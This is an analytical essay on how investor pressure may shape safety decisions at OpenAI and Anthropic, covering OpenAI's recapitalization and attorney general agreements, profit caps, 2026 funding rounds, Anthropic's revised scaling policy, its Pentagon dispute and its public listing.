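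SoftBank's deadline probably gave more bargaining power to everyone whose agreement OpenAI needed. The attorneys general could have cost the company up to $20 billion by continuing their reviews into 2026. Microsoft's 2019 agreement had let it block changes to OpenAI's structure, and if Microsoft still had that right, the deadline made its consent more valuable. GeekWire reports that Microsoft gave up its first claim on OpenAI's new computing orders and let OpenAI develop products with other companies. In exchange, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

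Microsoft also removed the clause that let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models run until 2032 even if the panel agrees. The board therefore lost its power to decide alone whether OpenAI had reached AGI, even though no investor had a vote on the question.

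### OpenAI before and after

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the PBC's directors through a special class of stock, Class N. Like Anthropic's founder share and its trust's share, Class N stock keeps its power no matter how many ordinary shares the company sells. The ownership figures below come from OpenAI's and Microsoft's October 2025 announcements.

| | Before the recapitalization | After |
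|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The nonprofit's board ran the for-profit arm directly | The foundation appoints the PBC's directors |
| What limits investors' returns | Caps, starting at 100 times the investment for the first investors | Nothing |
| What the foundation owns | Everything above the caps and a small share below them | About 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
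| What Microsoft owns | A capped claim, equal to about 32.5% before the latest funding rounds | About 27%, with no cap |
| Who decides on safety | The nonprofit's board and its safety committee | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, and the PBC's directors may consider only the mission |

Investors got uncapped returns but no power to appoint directors. The December 2024 plan would have given them much more influence by ending the nonprofit's oversight of the company.

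### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that San Francisco's Superior Court can enforce. Neither side can end it without the other's consent. Several of its terms apply directly to mission decisions.

The PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This is much stricter than a PBC's ordinary duty to balance those interests against others. If delaying a dangerous model would lose OpenAI $10 billion in sales, its directors would break the rule by taking that loss into account.

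The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, so the PBC's directors cannot dissolve it or replace its members. It can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee and cannot sit on the PBC's board. He can attend all of that board's meetings and gets all the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. If the foundation and the PBC disagree about which staff and models the foundation needs for its work, the foundation's board decides. Kolter's committee therefore depends less on management's goodwill for information than Anthropic's trustees appear to.

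The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware law requires a PBC to report only every two years, and only to its stockholders.

Most of these terms preserved powers the nonprofit already had. Its board had given the safety committee its authority in September 2024, before the funding round closed, and the memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". But without the attorneys general's involvement, OpenAI might have carried out its original plan, which would have left the committee without a company to oversee.

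Critics were divided about the result. Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the open letter to the attorneys general, welcomed the mission-only rule as a critical foundation. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Sam Altman in 2023 supports his broader point better than that reason does. The nonprofit's board had full legal control and used it because it no longer trusted Altman, but he was reinstated within days.

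A clear weakness of the agreement is that most of the foundation's directors can also sit on the PBC's board. Within a year, only Kolter and one other director had to be on the foundation's board but not the PBC's. The rest may have to judge, as directors of the charity, whether they themselves have run the company properly. OpenAI must train them every year in the difference between the two roles.

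The foundation's board can also give up its Class N stock, and with it control. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. This gives the state time to go to court, but not the power to forbid the change by itself. A future investor could therefore offer OpenAI a large sum on condition that the foundation hand over its Class N stock, and the directors would face the same kind of choice as in 2025.

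The memorandum gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors but does not use that word for the power to remove them. This difference is worth checking in the PBC's charter. If other stockholders can also remove directors, investors have more formal control than the summary suggests, although the foundation would still choose the replacements.

### What the profit cap was worth

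Suppose a nonprofit controls Quayside, the invented AI developer, and an investor pays $300 million for 30% of the company. If the investor's return is capped at 100 times the investment, it can receive at most $30 billion, and the nonprofit owns anything above that. For simplicity, assume no later share sales, which would dilute the stake.

| Value of Quayside | Investor's payoff without a cap | Investor's payoff with a cap | What the cap gives the nonprofit |
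|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $150 billion | $30 billion | $120 billion |
| $1 trillion | $300 billion | $30 billion | $270 billion |

The cap also changes which risks the investor wants Quayside to take. Suppose Quayside is worth $100 billion and has a powerful model it does not fully understand. Releasing the model has an even chance of making the company worth $1 trillion or nothing. Without a cap, the investor's stake is worth $30 billion if Quayside waits and $150 billion on average if it releases the model. With the cap, the stake is worth only $15 billion on average after a release, so the investor would rather Quayside wait.

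This effect appears only near the cap. If Quayside were worth $10 billion and the gamble could make it worth $100 billion, the investor would want the release with or without a cap. OpenAI's cap would have restrained investors only after they had made enormous returns, so it did little to make Microsoft cautious in 2023.

Critics of the recapitalization argue that the public, through the nonprofit, lost the value above the caps. A rough estimate is possible from the 2023 terms that David Schizer described in court, under which the nonprofit would receive about $6 billion of the first $275 billion. If every later dollar went to the nonprofit, its old claim compares with a 26% stake like this:

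| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share on the 2023 terms | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

The foundation is better off with its shares only if OpenAI eventually pays out less than about $363 billion. Investors now value the company at well over $1 trillion, so they must expect it to pay out far more than that. If those expectations are correct, the critics are right that the nonprofit gave up a great deal.

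The estimate makes the old terms look somewhat better than they were because it leaves out everyone who invested after 2023 and the 20% annual increase in Microsoft's cap from 2025. Four of those increases would raise the break-even point to about $500 billion, though the old claim would still be worth more than twice the new stake if OpenAI paid out $1 trillion. The table also leaves out the foundation's right to extra shares, which would return part of the loss if the price rose more than tenfold.

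A better answer from OpenAI's defenders is that the company might never have earned such sums without the new money. SoftBank's contract offers some evidence for this. SoftBank would have invested $20 billion with the caps in place and up to $40 billion without them, at the same pre-investment valuation of $260 billion. The caps would therefore have reduced SoftBank's investment by up to half, but not prevented it.

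That supports OpenAI's case for conventional shares without profit caps, but not the part of the December 2024 plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, because SoftBank's published terms included no condition about control.

### The money raised in 2026

Investors put far more into OpenAI after the recapitalization than before it. By the end of March 2026, the company had raised $122 billion in a round that valued it at $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

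SoftBank attached only customary closing conditions to its new investment in OpenAI, which would raise its stake to about 13% (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It planned to pay in installments of $10 billion and borrowed the whole July installment (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). An investor that borrows to buy shares may need the price to keep rising, or a listing that lets it sell, more urgently than one that uses spare cash.

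Amazon's money came with stronger conditions. Amazon paid $15 billion at the start, and the other $35 billion depended on a stock market listing or a milestone that Bloomberg calls technological. GeekWire found in the filings that either event would require Amazon to buy the remaining shares, but that it could also choose to buy them at any time. The obligation would end on December 31, 2028, or earlier if the companies ended their agreement to develop products together. Amazon and OpenAI redacted the definition of the milestone.

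Going public is also a decision about a company's structure, so Amazon's contract could have put pressure on OpenAI's board much as SoftBank's had. A board that wanted to keep the company private for safety reasons would have had to wait for up to $35 billion of Amazon's money, reach the secret milestone, or hope that Amazon paid early.

Amazon paid early, investing another $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The listing clause cannot have forced these payments, because it gave Amazon until at least five business days after OpenAI published a prospectus, and OpenAI had not published one. Either OpenAI reached the milestone or Amazon chose to buy. Drecksler (2026) points out in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* that Amazon did not specify in its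 filing which milestones released the money.

If the milestone measured a model's abilities, OpenAI had a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to build that model sooner. Some commentators guessed that the milestone was AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when it reaches AGI, but that doesn't rule out a payment that depends on reaching some other level of ability. Without the text of the condition, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it affected a safety decision.

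OpenAI began raising money again in the autumn. In September, investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion while the company wanted $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). By November 12 it had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (CNBC figures, cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). It was reportedly seeking $20 billion, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the round was still open (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March*, 2026).

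Unless the foundation bought or received more shares, these rounds diluted its stake from 26% to about 22% during the year. A 22% stake was worth roughly $275 billion at the November valuation. The foundation's power to appoint directors did not change.

As of February 2026, after Amazon had invested, Microsoft still had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue, including revenue from sales through other cloud companies. Microsoft's cloud service also remained the only outside one to offer OpenAI's basic programming interface, which handles each request independently. Amazon became the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft, but it now has two very large investors that are also its suppliers and distributors.

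### Musk's lawsuit and the postponed listing

Musk's lawsuit sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) and asked the court to remove Altman and reverse the restructuring. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Because the finding was about timing, it didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The dismissal did remove an obstacle to a stock market listing, at least until Musk's promised appeal was decided.

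OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had filed confidentially for a listing. It had not chosen a date, and said that some of its plans would be easier as a private company. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year. He told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety, and that the company felt no pressure (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

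Safety may not have been Altman's only reason to wait. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had dropped sharply after its listing. Investors were also offering less than OpenAI thought it was worth. Altman could afford to wait partly because Amazon had already paid.

In the same interview, Altman defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", saying the company needed to be able to make decisions not obviously in its shareholders' interest. In December 2024, OpenAI had planned to remove the nonprofit's oversight, the part of the structure that best protects such decisions.

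### What OpenAI could have negotiated

OpenAI had considerable bargaining power in October 2024. It asked its new investors not to back competitors such as Anthropic and xAI, according to The Verge (2024), so it could probably also have asked for a less dangerous penalty than a refund. The request not to back competitors achieved little, since Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX all later invested in Anthropic.

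The simplest protection would have been to limit the funding condition to investors' returns and state that the nonprofit would keep control. There is strong evidence that investors would have accepted this. SoftBank's 2025 condition concerned only the waterfall (the rules for distributing profits), and SoftBank paid in full after OpenAI had promised to keep the nonprofit in charge. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank then committed $110 billion to OpenAI, even though they could not appoint its directors and its safety committee could halt its products.

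This evidence is limited because by 2025 the attorneys general had made it clear that OpenAI could not easily remove the nonprofit, so investors had to accept its control or not invest. A company that only says it prefers to keep control may face more resistance than one that can point to a regulator. OpenAI could have consulted both attorneys general before promising investors a new structure, and then offered only terms the attorneys general were likely to allow.

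OpenAI might also have replaced the refund with a lower share price. The October 2024 investors bought about 4.2% of the company. If the contract had cut their valuation by a third when the nonprofit refused to restructure, they would have owned about 6.3%. The other owners would then have given up about 2 percentage points of the company, instead of OpenAI repaying $6.6 billion in cash. ITPro reported that some investors could renegotiate, which suggests that they might have considered such a term.

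The evidence that investors would have accepted permanent caps is weaker. SoftBank would have invested $20 billion under the old terms, but it might have expected OpenAI to change them later. A compromise could have given the nonprofit a growing share, rather than all, of the profits above a high threshold. OpenAI's investors accepted a small version of this idea in the foundation's right to extra shares, which takes effect only after 15 years.

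Investors could also have agreed to pause the deadline while a regulator reviewed the plan. SoftBank allowed a short extension in some circumstances, so the date was negotiable. If investors had insisted on both a refund and a fixed date, OpenAI's board could have left the refundable money unspent until it had decided about the structure. That would have defeated much of the purpose of raising the money, since OpenAI needed it for computing. A company that has to spend the money before it decides should assume that it has already agreed to the change.

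## Testing whether investor pressure has changed safety decisions

Investors wrote their demands for OpenAI's restructuring into contracts with deadlines, so outsiders could compare those demands with what the company did. Most pressure is harder to trace. An investor may only hint that a delay will hurt the next funding round, and managers may weaken a safety rule for reasons unrelated to investors. A company that becomes less careful after raising money has drifted from its mission, but investors may not have caused the drift.

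### Amoral drift

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, used the term "amoral drift" for what happens when a company whose owners have consciences ends up acting as if they had none. This can happen through a takeover. Suppose Quayside, the invented AI developer, has many small shareholders, and its shares are worth $100 while it keeps a costly safety rule. A bidder who plans to drop the rule offers $110. Each shareholder would give up $50 a share to save the rule, but has only a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing the offer costs about $10 a share, while the expected benefit is 1% of $50, or 50 cents. So each shareholder sells, and the rule is dropped even though they all wanted to keep it.

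In a vote, a shareholder who opposes the sale loses the $10 only if their vote is decisive, and in that case it also saves the rule. The expected cost falls to 10 cents while the expected benefit stays at 50 cents, so the people who would have sold vote to keep the rule. Hart and Zingales concluded that companies should ask shareholders what they want instead of assuming they want the highest price.

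Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School later applied the idea to AI companies. Anthropic's founder share blocks a hostile takeover, but drift can happen without one. At OpenAI in 2023, the pressure came from a supplier and the staff, neither of whom had to buy shares. An employee who has doubts about a release can reason as the small shareholder does, since objecting has personal downsides and probably won't change anything. Managers can reason the same way if they think a pause would only let competitors pass them.

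### A method for judging drift

Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test of a public benefit commitment comes when the benefit is costly. An observer can apply that test in four steps:

1. Record the commitment word for word, with its date and the people who have the power to change it. Companies can edit their web pages, so keep a copy.
2. Find a decision in which keeping the commitment would have cost sales, funding or a customer. If it cost nothing, the commitment has not had a test.
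3. Work out what the investors wanted and what each of them could withhold. Do this before looking at what the company did, because it is easy to read a motive into a known result.
4. Compare investor pressure with the other explanations, using what each one predicts.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Investor pressure | The company favors revenue when it needs money and is more careful when it has plenty |
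| Competition | Rules loosen as competitors catch up, even if the company is rich |
| Government pressure | Changes follow laws, orders or threats, and competitors under the same government make similar changes |
| Founders' own beliefs | Decisions match what the founders argued before they had much money to lose |
| New evidence | Test results come before the change, and some rules become stricter while others loosen |

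Investor pressure and competition overlap as causes, since falling behind competitors hurts a company partly because investors and customers may leave. To separate the two, it helps to ask whether the company would have made the same choice if it had faced the same competitors but been funded by a donor instead of investors.

A change that investors like may also be good for the mission, so whether investors caused a decision is a separate question from whether the decision was worse. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that guardians who can override investors may harm both the investors and the mission. Its title refers to the ice cream maker whose independent board fought its owner, Unilever, for years. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever installed such guardians: one failed badly, OpenAI went through one crisis, and Anthropic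 had just filed to go public.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to train any new model until it could guarantee that its safeguards would be sufficient, but it dropped that pledge on February 24, 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, according to a summary of TIME's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. It will delay development only if it leads the AI race and sees a material risk of catastrophe. Purnell reported in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* that Anthropic no longer promises to delay if it believes it lacks a significant lead.

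Anthropic's new policy lets it continue with its next model even if it cannot show that its safeguards are adequate, provided a competitor is about to train one just as powerful. The old policy would have required it to stop in that situation. This change matters because frontier developers are often close in capability.

Anthropic and its staff gave several reasons:

- **Competition.** Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".
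- **Politics.** Anthropic said the policy environment had changed. Anonymous blog Parallax's *the trust* adds that the old commitment had become an easy target for opponents of regulation, and that the strictest safeguards needed coordination across the industry.
- **Honest testing.** Parallax also reports an internal explanation by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. He reportedly said that the strict promise put pressure on teams to play down how capable their models were.

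The last reason is the most interesting, although it comes secondhand from an anonymous writer. If a high test score can stop a company's most important project, the people running the test have a reason to find a low one. A softer rule might lead them to measure more honestly, but the company could also have addressed the problem by having outsiders run the tests.

In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She also thinks its policies always focused on distant catastrophes and neglected harm from current products, such as the use of Claude in fraud.

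Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the pledge was gone 12 days after the $30 billion funding round closed on February 12, but Anthropic raised money so often that a coincidence was likely. It signed or completed large financing deals in at least six of the 15 months from September 2025 to November 2026, so a revision in a randomly chosen month would have had at least a 40% chance of falling in one of those months.

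Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that investors caused the revision at 20%. If a revision caused by investors were certain to fall in a funding month, and one with other causes had a 40% chance of doing so, the timing would multiply the odds by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, raising the probability to about 38%. The true figure is lower because investors could also have pressed for a change in another month.

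No one is known to have been outvoted either. Amodei and the board approved the revision unanimously. The board included directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), although they did not hold a majority until seven weeks later. Tech Trenches accepts that nobody forced the company to act, but finds this more worrying, because the company still dropped a sincere promise once it became a disadvantage.

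Competition has the most direct support, because Kaplan named it and the new policy depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. The founders' beliefs are also consistent with the change. Amodei wrote in his reply to critics, printed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Anthropic can improve the industry far more effectively from the frontier. But Anthropic already believed this when it made the pledge in 2023, so the belief alone can't explain why it dropped the pledge.

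Between 2023 and 2026, competitors caught up, the US government lost interest in regulation, and keeping the pledge became far more expensive. Investors contributed to that expense, because a company valued at $380 billion has more growth to protect than a small laboratory, and by then the company also had much larger computing bills. Investors could have helped end the pledge in this way without asking anyone to remove it, and there is no public evidence that any of them asked.

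In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas interviewed Tallarita about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The lost pledge suggests that the people who make a commitment should not be able to cancel it alone, as the chief executive and the board could. OpenAI, by contrast, cannot end its memorandum with California's attorney general without the state's consent. Anthropic could make a similar contract with a regulator, or require the trustees' consent to any weaker policy. Badly designed rules would then be harder to fix, so the contract should cover a few essential promises and leave technical details to the company.

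### The defense department's demand

Anthropic faced a different test in the same weeks. The US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well as with the government.

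The defense contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than two days of revenue for Anthropic, which took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The designation was a much greater danger. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the US military, and a broad ban could have forced them to choose between the military and Anthropic, both important customers. The three companies were also Anthropic's investors and suppliers, and had good reason to want a quick compromise.

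In June, while the dispute was unresolved, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) could lead some ordinary investors to value its stock less, particularly if disputes like this one drew attention to that status.

Anthropic did not give up its two restrictions to end the dispute, whatever investors may have asked for in private. It challenged the designation in court, and on August 27, 2026, a federal court in Northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

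This refusal is the best evidence that investors do not control Anthropic's safety decisions. But the company had just received $30 billion, so it had enough money to risk offending someone. A public refusal can also attract customers and employees who admire it. And the dispute was about how a customer could use a finished model, so Anthropic did not have to stop building the next one, which would have cost far more.

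Anthropic loosened its scaling policy but kept its restrictions on military use. If investors had made both decisions, it would probably have loosened the restrictions too. The founders' beliefs explain both choices better. They think the company must stay at the frontier, so they would not stop developing AI if its competitors did not. They also have strong views about how governments should use AI, so they would refuse some military work.

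That explanation is not entirely reassuring. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. Founders convinced that their success makes the world safer can approve much commercial expansion without any pressure from shareholders.

### Restricted releases and two competing lists

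In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organizations that would use it for defense. Amodei counts the delay for most customers among the decisions that cost the company money. Investors who wanted faster growth would have preferred a wide release.

Anthropic may have had other reasons for the delay. A powerful model needs a lot of computing power, and a company short of it may have to limit sales anyway. Anthropic may also have feared government action or blame for an attack. Outsiders could tell these reasons apart only if Anthropic published when it made the decision and what it expected to earn from a wide release.

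Government orders cause a similar problem. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. Counting those withdrawn models as proof of restraint would give Anthropic credit for following an order. The newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that customers lose access whether a company pauses by choice or obeys an order. It adds that a pause under the company's own rules should begin before release and apply to building the next model, whereas the government had withdrawn existing ones.

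In October 2026 Amodei argued with Nathan Calvin, a critic from the advocacy group Encode, about Anthropic's record over the previous year. Mowshowitz sets out their lists of examples, from which these are taken:

| Calvin's signs of drift | Amodei's costly safety decisions |
|---|---|
| The weaker scaling policy | The delay of Mythos |
| A second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules for using models inside the company | Strict filters against help with biological weapons |
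| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The dispute with the defense department |
| Heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research | No sales to companies based in China |
| A draft federal bill that would override parts of state law | Support for California's AI safety law, SB 53 |

Amodei replied that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business, and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to act as it did in several cases, including some that the public can't see.

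Each man chose his own examples, so counting them proves little. Ten cases of restraint would mean more out of 12 difficult decisions than out of 200. An independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could instead take every model release in a year, note each time safety staff recommended a delay or restriction, and report how often management agreed. The evaluator could also check whether management agreed less often before a funding round.

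Defenders of Anthropic's wider strategy also have difficulty showing that the company has influenced other developers. Those developers have adopted similar safety frameworks, but pressure from regulators on all the companies could also explain the similarity, as Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics*.

### Staff wealth and the founders' pledge

Employees build and test the models, so they can affect safety decisions more directly than most shareholders can. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and many own its stock. If staff already had the same financial reason as outside investors to want a faster release, the investors might never have to ask for one.

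Suppose a safety tester owns 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million at the listing price of $83. If the tester's report leads to a delay and the share price falls by 20%, the tester loses $332,000. Most people in that position would try to be honest, but some might ask for another round of tests only when the result is unwelcome.

Selling shares reduces a safety tester's conflict of interest, because the tester then has less to lose if the share price falls. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, or about 2.4%, according to Anthropic (2026). A company could reduce the conflict by paying staff who assess dangerous models in cash instead of shares, or by letting them sell shares on a schedule fixed long in advance.

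Staff can also resist commercial pressure. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, and on the day of the listing he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company remained true to its vision.

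These accounts are better evidence of a change in culture than of investor influence. Anthropic's early employees came mostly from the AI safety community, and a company that quickly hires thousands of people will attract many with other interests. People who leave over safety are also more likely to speak to reporters than those who are content or who are unhappy but waiting to sell their stock.

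The co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity addresses part of the problem. At the listing price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $19.9 billion. After the donations, the founder would keep about $4 billion. If a safety delay then lowered the share price by 10%, the results would be as follows:

| | Before the delay | Loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the founder keeps | $4.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
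| Shares pledged to charity | $15.9 billion | $1.6 billion |

The pledge removes four-fifths of the founder's personal loss, and few people would live differently with $3.6 billion than with $4 billion. But founders who care about what their charities could do with $1.6 billion still have a reason to protect the share price. Generous founders may even find it easier to justify a risky release if the profits will pay for medicine rather than personal luxuries. A pledge is also a weaker safeguard while founders still hold the shares and can choose when to give them away.

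Anthropic has similarly tied its own giving to growth. According to *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), its new Public Benefit Fund was to receive 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If that baseline were $1.5 trillion, the fund would start with $75 billion. At $2.25 trillion, its share could be 7%, or $157.5 billion. The fund would give directors who want to do as much good as possible another reason to favor growth.

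### What the listing adds

On the first page of its prospectus, Anthropic reminded buyers of its duty as a public benefit corporation to balance their financial interests against its mission, but it did not promise that the mission would always come first. Legal experts told Ortutay that the arrangements leave the company wide leeway to decide whether it benefits society. Google's 2004 prospectus also included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding.

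The warning still has some value. An investor who read it before buying shares can hardly claim surprise if Anthropic gives up revenue for safety. Investors who dislike that possibility could offer a lower price or refuse to buy. The listing may therefore have given Anthropic somewhat more tolerant shareholders, at least among those who read the document.

Stavros Gadinis expects Anthropic's listing to bring out much more information, because securities law requires some of it and investors will ask questions. He thinks this could matter as much as the company's special structure. But disclosure rules mainly protect people who buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. A document about threats to the share price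 could leave out a dangerous decision that raises profits.

A stock market listing also changes what shareholders can sue over. If Anthropic claimed that a model had passed a safety test when it had failed, and the shares fell after the truth came out, people who had bought shares could sue over the false statement. They would not have to prove that the directors had balanced profit and the public interest badly, which is very difficult to prove. Investors could therefore punish dishonest safety claims even if they care only about money.

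The same threat gives lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer promises, because a company that never promised to delay a dangerous model cannot mislead anyone by releasing it. If Anthropic writes its safety policies in the cautious tone that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus, its statements will be more accurate, but observers will have fewer commitments to test.

A daily share price puts pressure on managers and staff, who can now see how investors judge each decision. Expectations were already high before the listing. When Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 45%, Mowshowitz called the growth disappointing, and the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. Managers used to such expectations may find it hard to announce a six-month delay.

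The price also gives outsiders a new way to measure what investors want. Financial economists compare a share's movement on the day of an announcement with the movement they would have expected from the market as a whole:

abnormal return = company's return − (β × market's return)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share price usually moves with the market. Suppose Anthropic announces a safety delay and its shares fall by 6% on a day when the market falls by 1%. If β is 1.5, the market's fall accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the drop, and the abnormal return is −4.5%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of $67.5 billion in market value.

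An abnormal fall in the share price shows that investors disliked the news, but they may have disliked what it revealed about the model more than the decision to delay it. The fall also doesn't show whether managers gave in to investors. To find out, an observer would have to check whether Anthropic later shortened the delay or avoided similar ones, and compare those choices with its choices before the listing.

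A company's market value depends on which shares the source counts, so it helps to check this before comparing figures. Nolan puts Anthropic's value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first trading day and closer to $1 trillion by November 28. Some of that apparent drop may come from counting shares differently. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion counting all 18.1 billion shares issued or promised, but only $1.1 trillion counting the 13.2 billion outstanding.

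### Anthropic's report on itself

Anthropic published its first Public Benefit Report in October 2026, shortly before the listing. It plans to publish one every year, which is twice as often as Delaware law requires. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* judges the company against five goals:

- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- Developers everywhere follow safe practices, backed by law.
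- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- Everyone shares the benefits.

Anthropic itself wrote the 12-page assessment in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), and the trustees added a closing commentary of at most two pages. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, wrote the foreword, which cites useful work as examples of progress. Claude helped the World Health Organization's Africa office cut the time needed for an Ebola situation report from as much as a day to under an hour, and it helped security teams find more than 33,000 serious software flaws.

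Such achievements can't show whether investor pressure has changed Anthropic's decisions, because helping the World Health Organization does not conflict with selling Claude. Most of the five goals also depend on governments and other companies, so whether Anthropic meets them is not a reliable measure of how well it decides. A test of drift would need a list of the year's hardest decisions, with what the safety staff advised, how much money was at stake and who made each decision.

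The trustees are better placed than the company's president to give an independent opinion. When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it stressed that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. Published criticism from them could matter even if they never removed a director. Removal may be difficult. One of the trust's four seats requires extra approval from the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, Ortutay reports, so the trustees can be sure of replacing only three of the seven directors. Their commentary would be most valuable if they named a decision they had opposed, or confirmed that management had shown them every serious disagreement about safety.

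### What would count as evidence of investor influence

Companies have to publish so little that outsiders struggle to judge their governance, Ellen Aprill of Loyola Law School told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. In the same article, Kevin Frazier said he had found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on a dangerous release. The strongest evidence would mostly be inside the company:

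| Finding | Strength as evidence | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| An investor asks for a safety decision to change, and managers cite the request when they change it | Very strong | Usually only through a lawsuit, an investigation or a leak |
| Directors reject a recommended delay because it would endanger a funding round | Very strong | Usually only through a lawsuit, an investigation or a leak |
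| A contract pays the company for releasing a model by a certain date | Strong evidence of pressure, weaker evidence that it worked | Sometimes, unless the company blacks out the terms |
| Safety staff lose more arguments when cash is short | Strong, if the pattern lasts for years | Cash is public for a listed company, but the arguments are not |
| The company reverses a safety decision after its share price falls | Moderate | Yes, if it announced both decisions |
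| Several safety researchers resign and independently describe the same investor demand | Moderate to strong | Yes, if they are free to speak |
| The company weakens a safety policy near a funding round | Weak by itself | Yes |

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public Microsoft's messages about possible directors, which would otherwise have stayed private. Anthropic has not faced a comparable case, so the lack of similar public messages from its investors is much weaker evidence against investor pressure than it would be after years of litigation.

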